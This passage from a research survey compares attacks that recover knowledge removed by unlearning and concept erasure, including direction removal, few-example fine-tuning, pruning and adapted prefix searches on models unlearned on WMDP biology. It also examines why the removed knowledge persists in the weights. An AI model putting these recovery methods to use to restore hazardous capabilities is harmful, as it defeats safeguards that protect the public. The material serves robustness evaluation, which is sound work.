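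Neither category exactly matches removal as defined by a reference model. Gradient ascent makes a concept unlikely by pushing the model away from it, whereas a model that had never seen the concept would not be expected to avoid it. Gradient ascent also affects neighbouring concepts more than methods in the other category do. The goal itself is sometimes unclear. For example, Lu and colleagues ask whether a model without Van Gogh's style should still be able to paint like Edvard Munch.

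### Erasure methods trained against attacks

Once attacks became routine, developers began including them in the erasure process. STEREO first searches for inputs that bring the concept back, then fine-tunes the model against them. In Lu and colleagues' tests, this kept accuracy on the erased concept at 6.3% under fitted vectors and 3.7% under UnlearnDiffAtk, but accuracy on other concepts was only 52.8%, compared with 70.4% for ESD-u and 75.0% for UCE.

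RECE is a low-compute extension of UCE that repeatedly finds the word vectors that would still produce the concept and edits those too. It kept accuracy on other concepts at 71.7% and held UnlearnDiffAtk to 7.2%, but a vector fitted afterwards still reached 58.2%. Editing the vectors found by one search evidently leaves others that can still produce the concept.

Huang and colleagues' Receler adds small modules to the network and trains them against adversarial prompts. It was the most stable method in Aladawi and colleagues' fine-tuning tests. Van Gogh's style stayed at 0% through all ten stages. Golf balls rose from about 5% to a peak of 20%, a partial return below the threshold for revival.

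AdvUnlearn also uses adversarial training. Liu and Zhang group it with methods that change the text encoder. Such a change could protect a hosted service, but someone with the weights could undo it by restoring the original encoder, provided the rest of the network could still generate the concept.

Meta-Unlearning, which Gao and colleagues presented in 2025, defends against hostile fine-tuning. While erasing a concept, it simulates the attack and trains the model so that relearning the concept also destroys harmless related concepts, which makes the erased concept harder to rebuild. Aladawi and colleagues object that the method can't distinguish an attacker from a customer who fine-tunes the model for a legitimate purpose. They estimate that it takes about two hours on a graphics card with more than 40 gigabytes of memory.

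Their own method, projected gradient unlearning, takes about six minutes and 12 gigabytes. It starts with a model that has already undergone erasure and a few concepts that look like the erased one. For golf balls, these include pearls, marbles and eggs. For each layer it finds the main directions that the network uses to draw these look-alikes and combines them in a projection matrix $P$. It then trains the model for another 100 steps, and removes from each gradient $g$ the part that lies along those directions:

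$$g_{\perp} = g - gP$$

After this treatment, the peak for Van Gogh's style in the ESD-u model fell from 71.4% to 28.6%, just under the 30% threshold for revival. This result is tentative because the margin is small and the style came back at the eighth checkpoint under two of the four settings tried. In the same model, golf balls returned at the fourth checkpoint instead of the first. In the ESD-x model, they returned at the fourth checkpoint with or without the treatment.

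Aladawi and colleagues describe applying the projection only during the 100 extra steps, so it isn't in place when a user fine-tunes the model afterwards. They say it guarantees that later fine-tuning can't undo the erasure, but this doesn't follow from the mathematics, and they have measured the protection in only a few cases.

In one comparison, shared appearance mattered more than shared category, a result that is useful beyond this method. Golf balls stayed unlearned longer when the look-alikes were pearls and eggs than when they were tennis balls and footballs.

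None of these studies ran both kinds of test on an attack-trained defence. Lu and colleagues tested STEREO and RECE against inputs but not against fine-tuning, and Aladawi and colleagues tested Receler against fine-tuning but not against fitted vectors. UCE's results differed greatly between the two kinds of test, so a defence that does well on one may not do well on the other.

Researchers have also tried to reduce the damage that erasing one concept does to others. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* reports that choosing a substitute for each erased concept preserves unrelated concepts better than using the same neutral substitute for all of them. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, argue that the usual checks miss much of the harm because their prompts have little to do with the erased concept. They propose measuring how well a model still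 draws things that resemble the erased concept or appear in similar settings.

Their erasure method, TICoE, also tries to cover more than one wording. To erase churches, it has a language model write variations such as "gothic church" and "ancient stone church", and turns each one into a vector $e_i$. During training it erases random mixtures

$$e_c = \sum_i w_i e_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

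with a little noise sometimes added, and uses pictures of churches as a further guide to what it should remove. The mixtures fill the space between the known descriptions, so a new phrase that falls among them should fail as well. A vector that an attacker fits to pictures is under no such restriction and can lie well outside that space.

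## Which attacks recover the most

The experiments described so far used different models, forget sets and scores, so their results can't be ranked. A fair ranking requires testing several attacks on the same unlearned models, which three studies have done with the biology part of WMDP.

### Six attacks on the same Zephyr models

Łucki and colleagues attacked three versions of Zephyr-7B: the public RMU model, a model they unlearned themselves using NPO with a retain loss, and a baseline for ordinary safety training. They trained the baseline with direct preference optimization (DPO), the technique from which NPO derives, to prefer a refusal over the correct option on hazardous questions. To get an answer even when a model would refuse, they took whichever of the four answer letters it assigned the highest probability.

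The fine-tuning attack trained each model with LoRA on five examples from the forget set or ten from the retain set. *Direction removal* averaged the difference between the activations of the unlearned and original models on hazardous questions, then subtracted that direction at every layer while the model ran. Targeted pruning set to zero the small share of weights (0.9% for RMU) that mattered for hazardous text but not for general questions. The optimized prefix came from a search on six questions. The *logit lens* turned the activations of a middle layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last.

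The original model scored 64.4%. The table gives accuracy after each attack, with the recovered share in brackets.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Direction removal | 64.7% (101%) | 45.1% (45%) | 50.7% (62%) |
| Fine-tuning, 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% (94%) | 47.4% (51%) | 57.3% (81%) |
| Fine-tuning, 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% (92%) | 52.7% (66%) | 57.0% (80%) |
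| Targeted pruning | 54.0% (70%) | 40.4% (31%) | 50.4% (62%) |
| Optimized prefix | 53.9% (70%) | 46.0% (47%) | 49.0% (58%) |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8% (6%) | 38.6% (26%) | 48.2% (56%) |

Direction removal and fine-tuning undid RMU almost completely. Direction removal does not change the weights, and the researchers computed the directions as averages instead of fitting them to the right answers, so it is very unlikely to have taught the model any biology. The ten retain-set examples used for fine-tuning were general biology papers, chosen to exclude the topics of the test. But for the NPO and refusal-trained models, the researchers turned these papers into multiple-choice questions, so part of the gain for those two models could come from practice with the format.

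Every attack except the logit lens recovered less hazardous knowledge from the NPO model than from the RMU model, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in NPO. NPO also did more damage, lowering MMLU accuracy by six points, compared with one for RMU. Direction removal lowered the NPO model's MMLU accuracy further, from 52.1% to 45.6%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set examples fully restored the hazardous knowledge in all three models, so NPO slowed recovery but did not prevent it.

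RMU was easier to undo than refusal training by every method except the logit lens. This supports, at least for RMU, the paper's argument that unlearning offers no special protection beyond safety training. NPO held up better than refusal training throughout, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers trained the NPO model at ten times the learning rate and for three passes through the data instead of two.

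Direction removal reached its 101% recovered share using directions computed from the original model, and an attacker who has that model has no reason to attack the unlearned one. Łucki and colleagues therefore also estimated the directions from the unlearned model alone, by comparing its activations on hazardous and harmless questions. This raised RMU's accuracy to 54.6%, a recovered share of 72%, and lowered its MMLU score by about three points.

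The ranking of the attacks was less clear in cybersecurity. Pruning, fine-tuning and direction removal each recovered between 93% and 95% of the accuracy lost to RMU, and the optimized prefix recovered 51%. Unlearning had lowered the score by only 15 points, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

### The same attacks in 2026

In *Beyond Forgetting*, researchers repeated these attacks on new models built from Zephyr-7B with methods related to RMU. Where RMU replaces the activation on hazardous text, the new method keeps the original activation $h_0$ and adds a scaled vector $\lambda$ to it, so that training aims for

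$$h_\theta = h_0 + c\,\lambda.$$

The vector can be random, or it can be a direction that represents a concept, such as truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal. The original model scored 63.9% on WMDP biology and the four unlearned models scored between 26.2% and 29.7%. The recovered shares, by choice of vector, were:

| Attack | Random | Truthfulness | Sentiment | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
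| Direction removal | 97% | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| Targeted pruning | 82% | 77% | 63% | 57% |
| Fine-tuning, 5 forget-set examples | 87% | none | 7% | 49% |
| Optimized prefix | 9% | 10% | none | 40% |

Direction removal again recovered nearly everything. The figures for pruning are slightly inflated because the researchers tried 25 settings and reported the one with the highest WMDP score.

Fine-tuning on five examples worked well against the random-vector model but failed against the truthfulness model, whose accuracy fell from 29.7% to 25.3%. The truthfulness model's MMLU score also fell by more than seven points in that run, so the fine-tuning had damaged the model. The researchers also varied the number of examples from 5 to 1,000, and they report full recovery after fine-tuning on a small number of texts from the forget set or from general biology. A developer who tested only five examples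 would have judged the truthfulness model far safer than it was.

They also built models that forget by subtracting a concept's direction from the activations instead of adding one. In the three that forgot a useful amount, with scores between 38.8% and 48.3%, the ranking of the attacks changed. Fine-tuning on five examples recovered 77% to 100% of the loss, while direction removal recovered only 47% to 79%. The strongest attack therefore depends partly on how unlearning changed the activations.

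Some of the clearest evidence of hidden knowledge comes from attacks that fine-tuned a model on one subject and tested it on another. Five cybersecurity texts raised the random-vector model's biology score from 26.8% to 58.1%, recovering 84% of the lost score, almost as much as five biology texts did. The cybersecurity texts can't have taught the model biology. They probably restored its score because the researchers had unlearned both subjects together, so undoing the shift for one would also undo it for the other. Five biology texts recovered 46% of the lost cybersecurity score. Fine-tuning carried over much less between subjects in the models with concept vectors.

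Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, however, did not bring the knowledge back in *Beyond Forgetting*. This is compatible with the recovery from "unrelated" data that Łucki and colleagues report, because the two papers use the word differently. The general biology papers that Łucki and colleagues call unrelated count as relevant in *Beyond Forgetting*, and they restored the knowledge in both studies. Wikipedia text had also served as the retain set during unlearning. The models already behaved normally on it, so further training on similar text may have changed the weights little. The result doesn't hold for every method, because O'Brien and colleagues found that Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breakers.

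### Eleven attacks on 65 Llama models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of the model during each training run. One public model brought the total to 65.

Five of their attacks changed only the input. Two used the model's gradients to search for an effective prompt, one favoured text to which the model assigned high probability, one used wording proposed by another language model, and one used a handwritten prompt. The other six were *tampering attacks*, which change the weights or activations. Two of these added optimized vectors to the model's embeddings or to an inner layer, and another pruned the least important 15% of the weights. The other three were fine-tuning with LoRA,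 fine-tuning all the weights, and LoRA fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. Each attack had to work for every question at once, so it could not simply force the answer to a particular question.

The table covers the best version from each method. The original model scored 0.70 on WMDP biology and 0.78 on MT-Bench, a test of written answers used here to check fluency.

| Method | After unlearning | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench |
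|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 (4%) | 0.67 (93%) | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 (18%) | 0.57 (70%) | 0.68 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 (18%) | 0.64 (84%) | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 (2%) | 0.65 (88%) | 0.71 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 (30%) | 0.71 (102%) | 0.76 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.26 | 0.28 (5%) | 0.66 (91%) | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 (2%) | 0.36 (19%) | 0.12 |
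| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 (3%) | 0.64 (85%) | 0.78 |

RepNoise pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards noise, ELM trains the model to imitate a model that lacks the knowledge, and PB&J edits the activations with learned projections. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during unlearning.

For every method, tampering recovered far more than any prompt. Even the small gains from prompts may overstate how much knowledge returned, because the best input attack also raised the original model's score, from 0.70 to 0.75. Some of RMU's rise from 0.26 to 0.34 could likewise come from doing better on the test in general. The best tampering attack raised the original model only to 0.71, so general improvement can't account for RMU's score of 0.57 after tampering.

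Che and colleagues selected the best version of each method with an *unlearning score*:

$$S = \frac{(A_0-A_U)-(B_0-B_U)}{A_0-0.25}$$

Here $A_0$ and $A_U$ are the WMDP scores before and after unlearning, and $B_0$ and $B_U$ are averages of three utility tests. A model that falls to guessing level on WMDP and loses no utility scores 1. A high score did not mean that the unlearning would withstand an attack. Circuit breakers scored highest at 0.96 and ELM second at 0.95, but tampering recovered 91% of the lost accuracy from circuit breakers and all of it from ELM.

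TAR was the only method that resisted tampering, but it left the model barely able to write a fluent answer, with an MT-Bench score of 0.12. Its unlearning score was 0.09. Gradient difference damaged the model's fluency almost as badly, yet tampering still recovered 93% of the removed knowledge, so losing fluency alone doesn't make a model resistant.

According to the paper, unlearning "can easily be undone within 16 steps of fine-tuning", and the runs used at most 128 examples. But its list of settings includes one run of 25 steps and three of 50, all on 400 examples. The broader claim doesn't depend on those longer runs, because a single step on 64 general biology papers raised the WMDP score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. The models can't have learned that much hazardous biology from one update on papers outside the forget set.

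Tampering also took less computation. Che and colleagues count forward passes, in which the model processes text, and backward passes, which compute gradients. One of the gradient-guided prompt searches took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes. Pruning took 224, the vector attacks took 600 passes of each kind, and most of the fine-tuning runs took between 1 and 16 of each. These counts measure computation only roughly, because a pass can cover many examples or few.

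### Why prompt attacks worked in one study and not another

Łucki and colleagues used an optimized prefix to recover 70% of the accuracy lost to RMU, while the best of five input attacks that Che and colleagues tested recovered 18%. Łucki and colleagues attribute the difference to adapting the attack to the unlearning method.

An ordinary gradient-guided search adjusts a prompt to make a chosen reply more likely. The noise that RMU produces on hazardous subjects makes the model's gradients a poor guide. Łucki and colleagues instead searched for a prefix that would make the unlearned model's activations resemble the original model's, so that the noise would not appear. Che and colleagues used established attacks with few changes, and for the gradient-guided ones they generally reported the average of several attempts instead of the best.

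A simpler experiment on RMU shows how much adapting an attack to the model can matter. Łucki and colleagues inserted stray characters into the questions. Accuracy hardly changed when they spaced the characters at regular intervals, but when they used the model's activations to choose the positions, the RMU model scored within 2.2 points of the original model on the same altered questions.

The studies also used different base models, Zephyr in one and Llama-3 in the other. Neither study ran the other's attacks on its own models, so their results alone can't separate the effect of the base model from the effect of adaptation.

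The 2026 results complicate both explanations. The researchers used the adapted attack on models built from Zephyr, but it recovered only 9% with a random vector. They suggest that the search still lacked useful gradients because of the altered activations. An attack tailored to RMU may also not suit the newer method, because adding a vector to an activation differs slightly from replacing it.

The format of the prompt may matter too. Prompts for chat models normally have special markers around each turn of a conversation, but testers often leave them out of multiple-choice questions. One of Łucki and colleagues' prefixes gave an accuracy of 51.4% with the markers and 31.2% without them. An early version of their refusal-trained model, trained only on prompts with markers, scored 28.7% with them and 46.8% without them, so removing the markers was enough to expose much of the knowledge. The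 2026 study optimized its prefixes with the markers in place, and its result might have been different without them.

Adapting an attack doesn't always make it stronger. *RepSelect* (2026) tested an adaptive attack on unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B and found it weaker than ordinary fine-tuning in every case. The attack recovered little beyond what the models still knew after unlearning. On the biology test with Qwen, though, several unlearning methods had removed so little that there was almost nothing to recover. Three of the six methods left the probability of recalling the right answer at 0.067, the same as before unlearning.

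### What a tampering test can predict

Che and colleagues argue that attacks on a model's weights can help estimate how well an unknown prompt attack might do. Testing them could therefore be useful even to a company that lets customers send only text, since it can't try every possible prompt.

Across the 65 models, a model that resisted one input attack usually resisted the others, and the success of any two input attacks had a correlation of between 0.78 and 0.97. Tampering attacks correlated less strongly with input attacks and with one another, but pruning, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text and the two vector attacks tended to correlate positively with input attacks. When Che and colleagues used the results of four attacks to predict the success of the strongest input attack, including tampering attacks raised the correlation between predicted and actual success from 0.77 to 0.83. Tampering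 results did not consistently improve predictions of the average success of input attacks.

Fine-tuning on biology texts is more useful as a cautious upper estimate of how much a prompt can recover. The better of the LoRA and full fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied a prompt attack that most of the researchers had no access to, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. So if brief fine-tuning recovers little from a model that still works well, a prompt is unlikely to recover much more.

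This pattern isn't guaranteed to hold. The 65 models all came from one base model, and most were successive versions from the same training runs, so they don't amount to 65 independent tests. In a separate experiment on models trained to refuse harmful requests, a commercial attack that worked over several turns of conversation did about as well as fine-tuning, so fine-tuning was no longer a reliable upper estimate. In *Beyond Forgetting*, the optimized prefix beat five-example fine-tuning on the truthfulness model, 33.1% to 25.3%. A single fine-tuning run with poorly chosen settings can make a model look safer than it is.

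A tampering result may also hold only for the test used to measure it. Scores on WMDP biology correlated at 0.64 with scores on the UK institute's own biology test. After Che and colleagues controlled for this correlation, the results of most tampering attacks on WMDP were only weakly related to performance on the institute's test.

Che and colleagues used principal component analysis to look for underlying patterns in the success of the eleven attacks, and found that three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation. The attacks overlapped enough that an evaluator could run fewer of them, provided they are of different kinds. The five sets of three attacks that best predicted the worst case each contained at least one tampering attack.

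### A ranking of the attacks

Only some of the results can be compared directly. The quantization averages measure overlap in wording on MUSE, so they can't be compared with recovered shares on WMDP. Results for image generators depend on whether a classifier recognizes an object, which has no equivalent in a multiple-choice test.

Even attacks on the same model can have scores that aren't comparable. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) runs four attacks on each unlearned model. It scores the attack that puts worked examples in the prompt by accuracy. It scores steering, which adds a vector to the activations, by the area under a curve that compares answers with and without steering, where 0.5 means no effect. An accuracy of 60% therefore can't be compared with an area of 0.60. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025), one attack supplies 15 or 20 tokens of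 the correct answer along with the question, so a high score would partly measure how well the model uses the hint.

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) comes closer to a common scale by scoring three prompt attacks on five unlearning methods with the ordinary WMDP procedure, although a lucky guess still counts as a success. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, compares relearning in the unlearned model with relearning in a reference model given the same training budget. None of the three WMDP comparisons above included a reference model, so their recovered shares don't fully separate hidden knowledge from knowledge or test skills that the attack supplied.

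The ranking below covers only WMDP biology in models with seven or eight billion parameters. Fine-tuning and direction removal recover the most knowledge, but which of the two recovers more depends on the unlearning method.

| Attack | Access needed | Cost | Typical recovered share | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction removal | Weights, plus the original model for the best results | Forward passes on sample questions, no training | 96–101% for RMU and related methods that add a vector | 72% for RMU without the original model; 45% for NPO; 47–79% where unlearning subtracted a direction |
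| Fine-tuning on a few forget-set or retain-set texts | Weights, or a fine-tuning service that accepts the texts | 1 to 50 steps | 70–102% | 51–66% for NPO; 19% for TAR; 0–49% for models with concept vectors after five examples |
| Targeted pruning | Weights | Scoring the weights on sample texts, then trying several settings | 57–82% | 31% for NPO |
| Prefix adapted to the unlearning method | Text input to use it; weights and the original model to find it | 1,500 optimization steps in the 2026 study | 47–70% | 0–10% for three of the four 2026 models that add a vector |
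| Off-the-shelf prompt attacks | Text input; weights for gradient-guided searches | From one handwritten prompt to 25,600 forward passes | 2–18% | 30% for ELM |
| Logit lens | Activations | One forward pass per question | 0–6% for RMU and the random-vector model | 26% for NPO; 56% for refusal training |

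## Measurements inside the model and what explains recovery

Attacks show that unlearned knowledge can come back. To find out where it was before then and why so little training can restore it, researchers examine the model's activations and weights. The two can give different results, because a fact stored in the weights may never show up in the activations.

### Reading answers from intermediate layers

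Łucki and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate layer, to read answers to WMDP questions inside Zephyr-7B. In the original model, they could already read correct answers at layer 19 of 32. After RMU, accuracy was close to chance at every layer. Li and colleagues had earlier used trained classifiers, which did only slightly better.

Direction removal and brief fine-tuning nevertheless restored nearly all the lost accuracy, so the weights still held the knowledge. The layers after the one that RMU disturbs could still work out the answer from ordinary activations, but they receive noise, so the lens has no answer to read. A null result from layer reading therefore shows that the model didn't compute the answer in a readable form for that input, but not what it would compute without the noise.

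### Removing a direction

In direction removal, $r$ is the average shift that unlearning caused in the activations on $n$ forget-set prompts $x_i$:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_u(x_i) - h_0(x_i)\big), \qquad h' = h - (h^{\top}\hat r)\,\hat r$$

Here $h_0$ and $h_u$ are the original and unlearned activations, and $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. The second formula removes the part of each activation along $\hat r$ while the model runs. If the answers return, the disturbance lay mostly along one direction and the rest of the network still works. If they don't, the knowledge may be gone, or the disturbance may involve several directions or vary between questions.

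A small independent test posted on a forum in 2026 applied this method to six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It recovered 57% of the lost WMDP biology accuracy after RMU, 61% after a variant of RMU, 64% after NPO and 19% after a method based on "I don't know" answers. Gradient difference and a variant of NPO showed no confirmed recovery. Removing random directions had no significant effect, so the gains depended on which directions were removed.

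The 64% for NPO means little because that model wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt. Even for RMU and its variant, the model's explanation supported only 40% to 47% of a small sample of newly correct answers. It supported 60% to 63% of answers that had been correct throughout, so some of the incoherence came from the unlearning itself.

In the same test, the experimenter checked whether the models were merely refusing to answer. The experimenter could isolate a refusal direction only in the RMU variant. Removing it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0% but restored no biology knowledge, so unlearning and refusal seem to be separate mechanisms in that model.

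### Finding stored concepts in the weights

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for the stored knowledge itself. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, whose output $o$ is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$o = \sum_j m_j v_j$$

The vectors $v_j$ are part of the weights, and the input determines the coefficients $m_j$. Multiplying a vector by the output matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score. For most vectors the highest-scoring tokens seem unrelated, but for some they share an obvious subject. One vector in Llama-2-7B-chat has "Harry", "Hog", "Ministry", "Herm" and "wand" among its top tokens. Hong and colleagues call vectors like this one *concept vectors*.

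The two models they studied, Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, each have 352,256 candidate vectors. They discarded 30% using a simple score, had GPT-4 rate how clearly the top 200 tokens of each remaining vector expressed one concept, and checked the highest-rated ones by hand. They then added random noise to each chosen vector and kept it only if the noise substantially changed the model's answers to questions about that vector's concept but not about other concepts. This left 285 vectors, 105 in Llama and 180 in OLMo.

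The unlearning methods that Hong and colleagues tested stopped the models from producing information about a concept but barely changed the concept's vector. Adversarial prompts that got around the unlearning raised the vector's coefficient, so the model was using the stored knowledge again. Damaging the vector directly removed the knowledge and made such prompts less successful. That last result follows partly from how they chose the vectors, since they had kept only those that changed the model's answers when damaged.

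An intact concept vector is good evidence that knowledge survived, but damage to the vector is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. This is because Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed other vectors for the same concept and that some concepts may have no vector of their own.

### Comparing representations before and after

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, compared a model's activations before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. Most of their measures use *principal components*, the directions along which activations vary most across inputs, ranked by the amount of variation.

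PCA similarity is the cosine of the angle between a layer's first principal component before and after unlearning, and is 1 if the direction is unchanged. To measure how far the activations moved, Xu and colleagues project them onto the plane of the original model's first two components. If $p_i$ and $p_i'$ are the average positions at layer $i$ before and after a change, the mean PCA distance over $L$ layers is

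$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert p_i' - p_i\rVert.$$

*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) asks whether two models find the same inputs alike. For each model it builds a table $K$ of the similarities between all pairs of inputs, with the averages subtracted, and compares the tables:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{Tr}(K_X K_Y)}{\sqrt{\text{Tr}(K_X^2)\,\text{Tr}(K_Y^2)}}$$

A value of 1 means the patterns of similarities are the same, and a value near 0 means they have almost no overlap. The last measure, *Fisher information*, shows how strongly each weight affects the model's predictions. It is the average squared gradient of the model's log-probability with respect to that weight.

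These measures show how much a model's processing has changed, not which facts it has kept. A model could lose a single fact with hardly any change in them, and RMU changes activations greatly but leaves the knowledge recoverable.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu and colleagues classify forgetting by two questions. It is *catastrophic* if performance on the retain set collapses along with performance on the forget set. It is *reversible* if brief fine-tuning brings the forget-set score almost back to its original level. With $E$ for accuracy, $\theta_0$ for the original weights, $\theta_r$ for the relearned weights and $T_f$ for the forget-set task, reversible forgetting means that

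$$E(\theta_0, T_f) - E(\theta_r, T_f) \approx 0.$$

Most of their experiments used Yi-6B, with abstracts of scientific papers and computer code as the forget set. They made either one unlearning request or a long series of requests, each applied to the model left by the previous one. The original model had an accuracy of 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. The table gives one example of each class, in percent:

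| Class | Unlearning | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Retain set, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, not catastrophic | Gradient ascent with KL penalty, one request | 71.0 | about 77 | 58.5 |
| Reversible, catastrophic | Gradient ascent, 100 requests, learning rate 0.000005 | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | Gradient ascent, 100 requests, learning rate 0.00003 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
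| Irreversible, not catastrophic | Gradient difference with WAGLE, 50 requests | 37.8 | 46.9 | 55.9 |

The two gradient-ascent models with 100 requests both appeared severely damaged after unlearning, yet one recovered completely and the other hardly at all. This difference was hard to predict from accuracy alone, but the models differed clearly in mean PCA distance, which was 11.5 for the one that recovered and 133.2 for the one that didn't.

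A common privacy test was misleading for the model that never recovered. The test uses the probabilities of a text's least likely tokens to judge whether the text was in the training data. After relearning, that model scored 74.5 on the test, above the original model's 70.8, although it got only 2.1% of the forget set right. Xu and colleagues explain that probabilities can recover faster on the forget set than on the retain set, which widens the gap the test measures without restoring usable knowledge.

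The last class in the table is what developers want, but the evidence for it is thin. WAGLE updates only the weights with the most influence on the forget set. Xu and colleagues trained a model unlearned this way on retain-set text, half as much as the forget set, and it recovered 22% of the lost accuracy. In another run, an equal amount of unrelated text recovered 7%. They call the result only "seemingly irreversible", and they did not report relearning on any of the forget set, although a tenth of it had restored performance in their main experiments. The retain-set score also fell by 10 and 14 points in these runs, which is a large drop for a class of forgetting that is supposed to leave other knowledge intact.

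The boundaries between the classes are loose elsewhere too. Xu and colleagues cite an NPO run as mild and easily reversed, but relearning did not raise its forget-set accuracy, which was 71.6% after unlearning and 71.2% after relearning.

### The Yi-6B case

In one experiment, fine-tuning succeeded completely where every other kind of attack failed. Xu and colleagues applied gradient ascent to Yi-6B for 100 requests at a learning rate of 0.000006, then tried to recover the forget set in five ways:

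| Yi-6B | Forget-set accuracy | Mean PCA distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.90% | 0 |
| Unlearned | 0.00% | 31.66 |
| 4-bit quantization | 0.00% | 32.21 |
| Five forget-set examples in the prompt | 0.01% | 30.83 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.03% | 29.14 |
| A fixed jailbreak prefix | 0.03% | 30.04 |
| Fine-tuning | 78.21% | 1.04 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that once a model has collapsed in this way, only an attack that substantially updates the weights can repair it. A model that fails at nearly everything can't make use of a better prompt, and even at a slightly lower learning rate, the same method had left the model with 6.2% accuracy on the retain set. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, quantization also failed to revive the models that plain gradient ascent had ruined. The case shows that prompts and quantization can miss knowledge in a broken model, but it doesn't show that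 they are weak attacks on a working one.

Fine-tuning on the forget set also teaches the model the forgotten text again, so Xu and colleagues varied the data in a second set of runs. Fine-tuning on 10% of the forget set raised accuracy to 67.28%, while the same amount of retain-set or unrelated text had almost no effect. But with as much text as the full forget set, retain-set text raised accuracy to 75.86% and unrelated text raised it to 65.66%.

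The model can't have learned the forgotten documents from the unrelated text, so training on that text must have repaired something the weights still held. That could be mostly general language ability, though. A reference model that had never seen these abstracts and programs would presumably score well above zero on them, but Xu and colleagues didn't train one.

### A small disturbance that training can remove

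Xu and colleagues explain their results by treating unlearning as a disturbance to the weights. If unlearning adds $E_i$ to the weights $W_i$ of layer $i$, the change in the network's output is approximately

$$\tilde f(x) - f(x) \approx \sum_i \big(W_L\cdots E_i\cdots W_1\big)x + \sum_{i<j}\big(W_L\cdots E_j\cdots E_i\cdots W_1\big)x + \cdots$$

The first sum has one term for each disturbed layer. The later sums contain products of two or more disturbances, which are negligible while every $E_i$ is small but grow quickly as the updates accumulate. On this account, a small disturbance distorts the output but leaves the internal representations recoverable, while a large one spread over many layers destroys them. A slight change near the output can make accuracy collapse, because the right token can then rank below a wrong one.

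Measurements taken after a single unlearning request are consistent with this explanation. PCA similarity and CKA stayed close to 1 in the gradient-ascent model, with small dips that relearning removed. Hong and colleagues' finding that concept vectors remained intact is also consistent with it.

But the disturbance can be large in the activations. Those of the Yi-6B model that recovered completely had moved by 31.66, and RMU relies on large displacements. The size of the displacement doesn't reliably predict recovery across methods. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent moved the activations by 2.56, and relearning restored accuracy from zero to 77.2%. NPO at a higher learning rate moved them less, by 1.26, yet relearning raised accuracy only from 20.6% to 43.6%. Xu and colleagues' distance measure works best for comparing runs of one method on one model.

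Their expansion also doesn't explain why ordinary training should remove the disturbance instead of adding another, because it describes only how far the output moves and not how it returns.

### Changes that fine-tuning reverses first

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, try to explain recovery by the direction of the changes. They took activations from the feed-forward blocks of Llama-3.1-8B on forget-set text and split them into principal components. The first few *dominant components* account for most of the variation between inputs, and many *minor components* account for the rest.

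Let $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ be the activations of the original, unlearned and relearned models, and $v_k$ the $k$th component. Xiao and colleagues measure how much of the unlearning lies along each component and how much of that relearning reverses:

$$\text{change}_k = \frac{|\langle h_u-h_o,\,v_k\rangle|}{\sum_j|\langle h_u-h_o,\,v_j\rangle|}, \qquad \text{recovery}_k = \frac{\langle h_u-h_r,\,v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u-h_o,\,v_k\rangle}$$

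A recovery of 1 means that relearning fully reversed the change made by unlearning. Unlearning mainly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along them but much less along the minor ones. The pattern was the same for gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking, which pushes the output of the feed-forward blocks away from its original direction. It also held for training with LoRA.

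Their derivation starts from the assumption that the weights move only a little, so that activations respond to weight changes in a straight line. A further simplification treats all directions of the activation as equally easy to move. One training step on an example then shifts the activations in proportion to the gradient $g$ that the loss sends back to them. Xiao and colleagues argue that these gradients vary from example to example along the same directions as the activations do. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along component $k$, the squared change along it after many steps is roughly proportional to $\sigma_k^2$, so unlearning acts mostly on the dominant components. Relearning follows the same rule, and after $T_r$ steps

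$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2 T_r}$$

for some constant $c$. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. An attack just long enough to reverse 99% of the change along the first reverses less than 5% along the second.

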